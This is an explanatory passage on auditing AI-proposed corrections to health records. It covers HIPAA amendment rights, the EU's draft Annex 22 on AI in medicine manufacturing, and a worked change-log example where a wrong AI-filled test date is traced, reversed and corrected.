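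In the US, HIPAA's privacy rules let patients request amendments to their health records. A hospital normally has 60 days to act and can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete. If it agrees, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or link to it, so it doesn't have to overwrite anything. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. These rights are a useful last check, but only if patients read their records and notice the mistake.

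The European Commission also published draft rules on AI in the manufacture of medicines in July 2025, as Annex 22 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice, and took comments until October. The draft covers models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models, and says that manufacturers should not use them in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical work, it makes qualified staff responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

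Under that wording, a manufacturer could not let a language model overwrite the production record of a batch of medicine, even if a person approved each change. The draft is not binding, so manufacturers need to check whether the final text keeps the exclusion.

### A change log entry

Suppose the date of the invented patient's last thyroid blood test is blank. A corrector fills in 12 February 2026 and a nurse approves it, but the true date is 9 March. The log might contain this entry.

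| Item | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Change number | 48213 |
| Field | Patient 7741, date of last thyroid blood test |
| Earlier value | (blank) |
| New value | 12 February 2026 |
| Proposed by | Corrector version 2.3, prompt version 12 |
| Reason | Missing date found in clinic letter |
| Source | Letter 88: "Seen in thyroid clinic on 12 February 2026" |
| Nurse's answer before seeing the suggestion | Can't tell |
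| Decision | Accepted by J. Moreno, 6 seconds after the suggestion appeared |
| Time of change | 4 June 2026, 10:41:53 UTC |
| Record later sent to | Patient's GP, 6 June 2026 |

The log contains several signs of a problem that can't be seen in the record. An auditor who searches for changes that a reviewer accepted after answering "can't tell" will find this one. The quoted passage shows the mistake, since it describes a visit to the clinic and doesn't mention a blood test. The approval time of six seconds suggests that the nurse didn't read it closely, although a short time alone wouldn't prove that.

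The version numbers let the auditor look for similar mistakes. A search for test dates that the model took from clinic letters under prompt version 12 might find 37 more. If a cleaning rule had made the change, the log would give the rule's number instead, and a single search for that number would list every row the rule had changed.

To reverse the change, the program adds a new log entry and leaves entry 48213 unchanged. The new entry restores the blank, names the auditor, gives the reason and refers back to 48213. Before it writes to the record, the program must check that the field still contains 12 February. If someone has since entered the right date, restoring the blank would delete it, so the program should stop and refer the case to a person.

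The nurse then asks the laboratory, which finds a result dated 9 March. A third entry records that date with the laboratory report as its source. Anyone who opens the log can now see that the field went from blank to 12 February, back to blank and then to 9 March, and who was responsible for each change. The corrector must not have permission to edit the log, or a faulty version could damage the evidence along with the record.

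Restoring the field in the hospital's database doesn't correct the GP's copy, which still has the wrong date. When a patient has asked for a correction, the GDPR generally requires the office to tell everyone who received the wrong data, and HIPAA has a similar rule for people who may rely on it. Here the hospital found the mistake itself, but it can still use the log to see where the record went and write to the GP.
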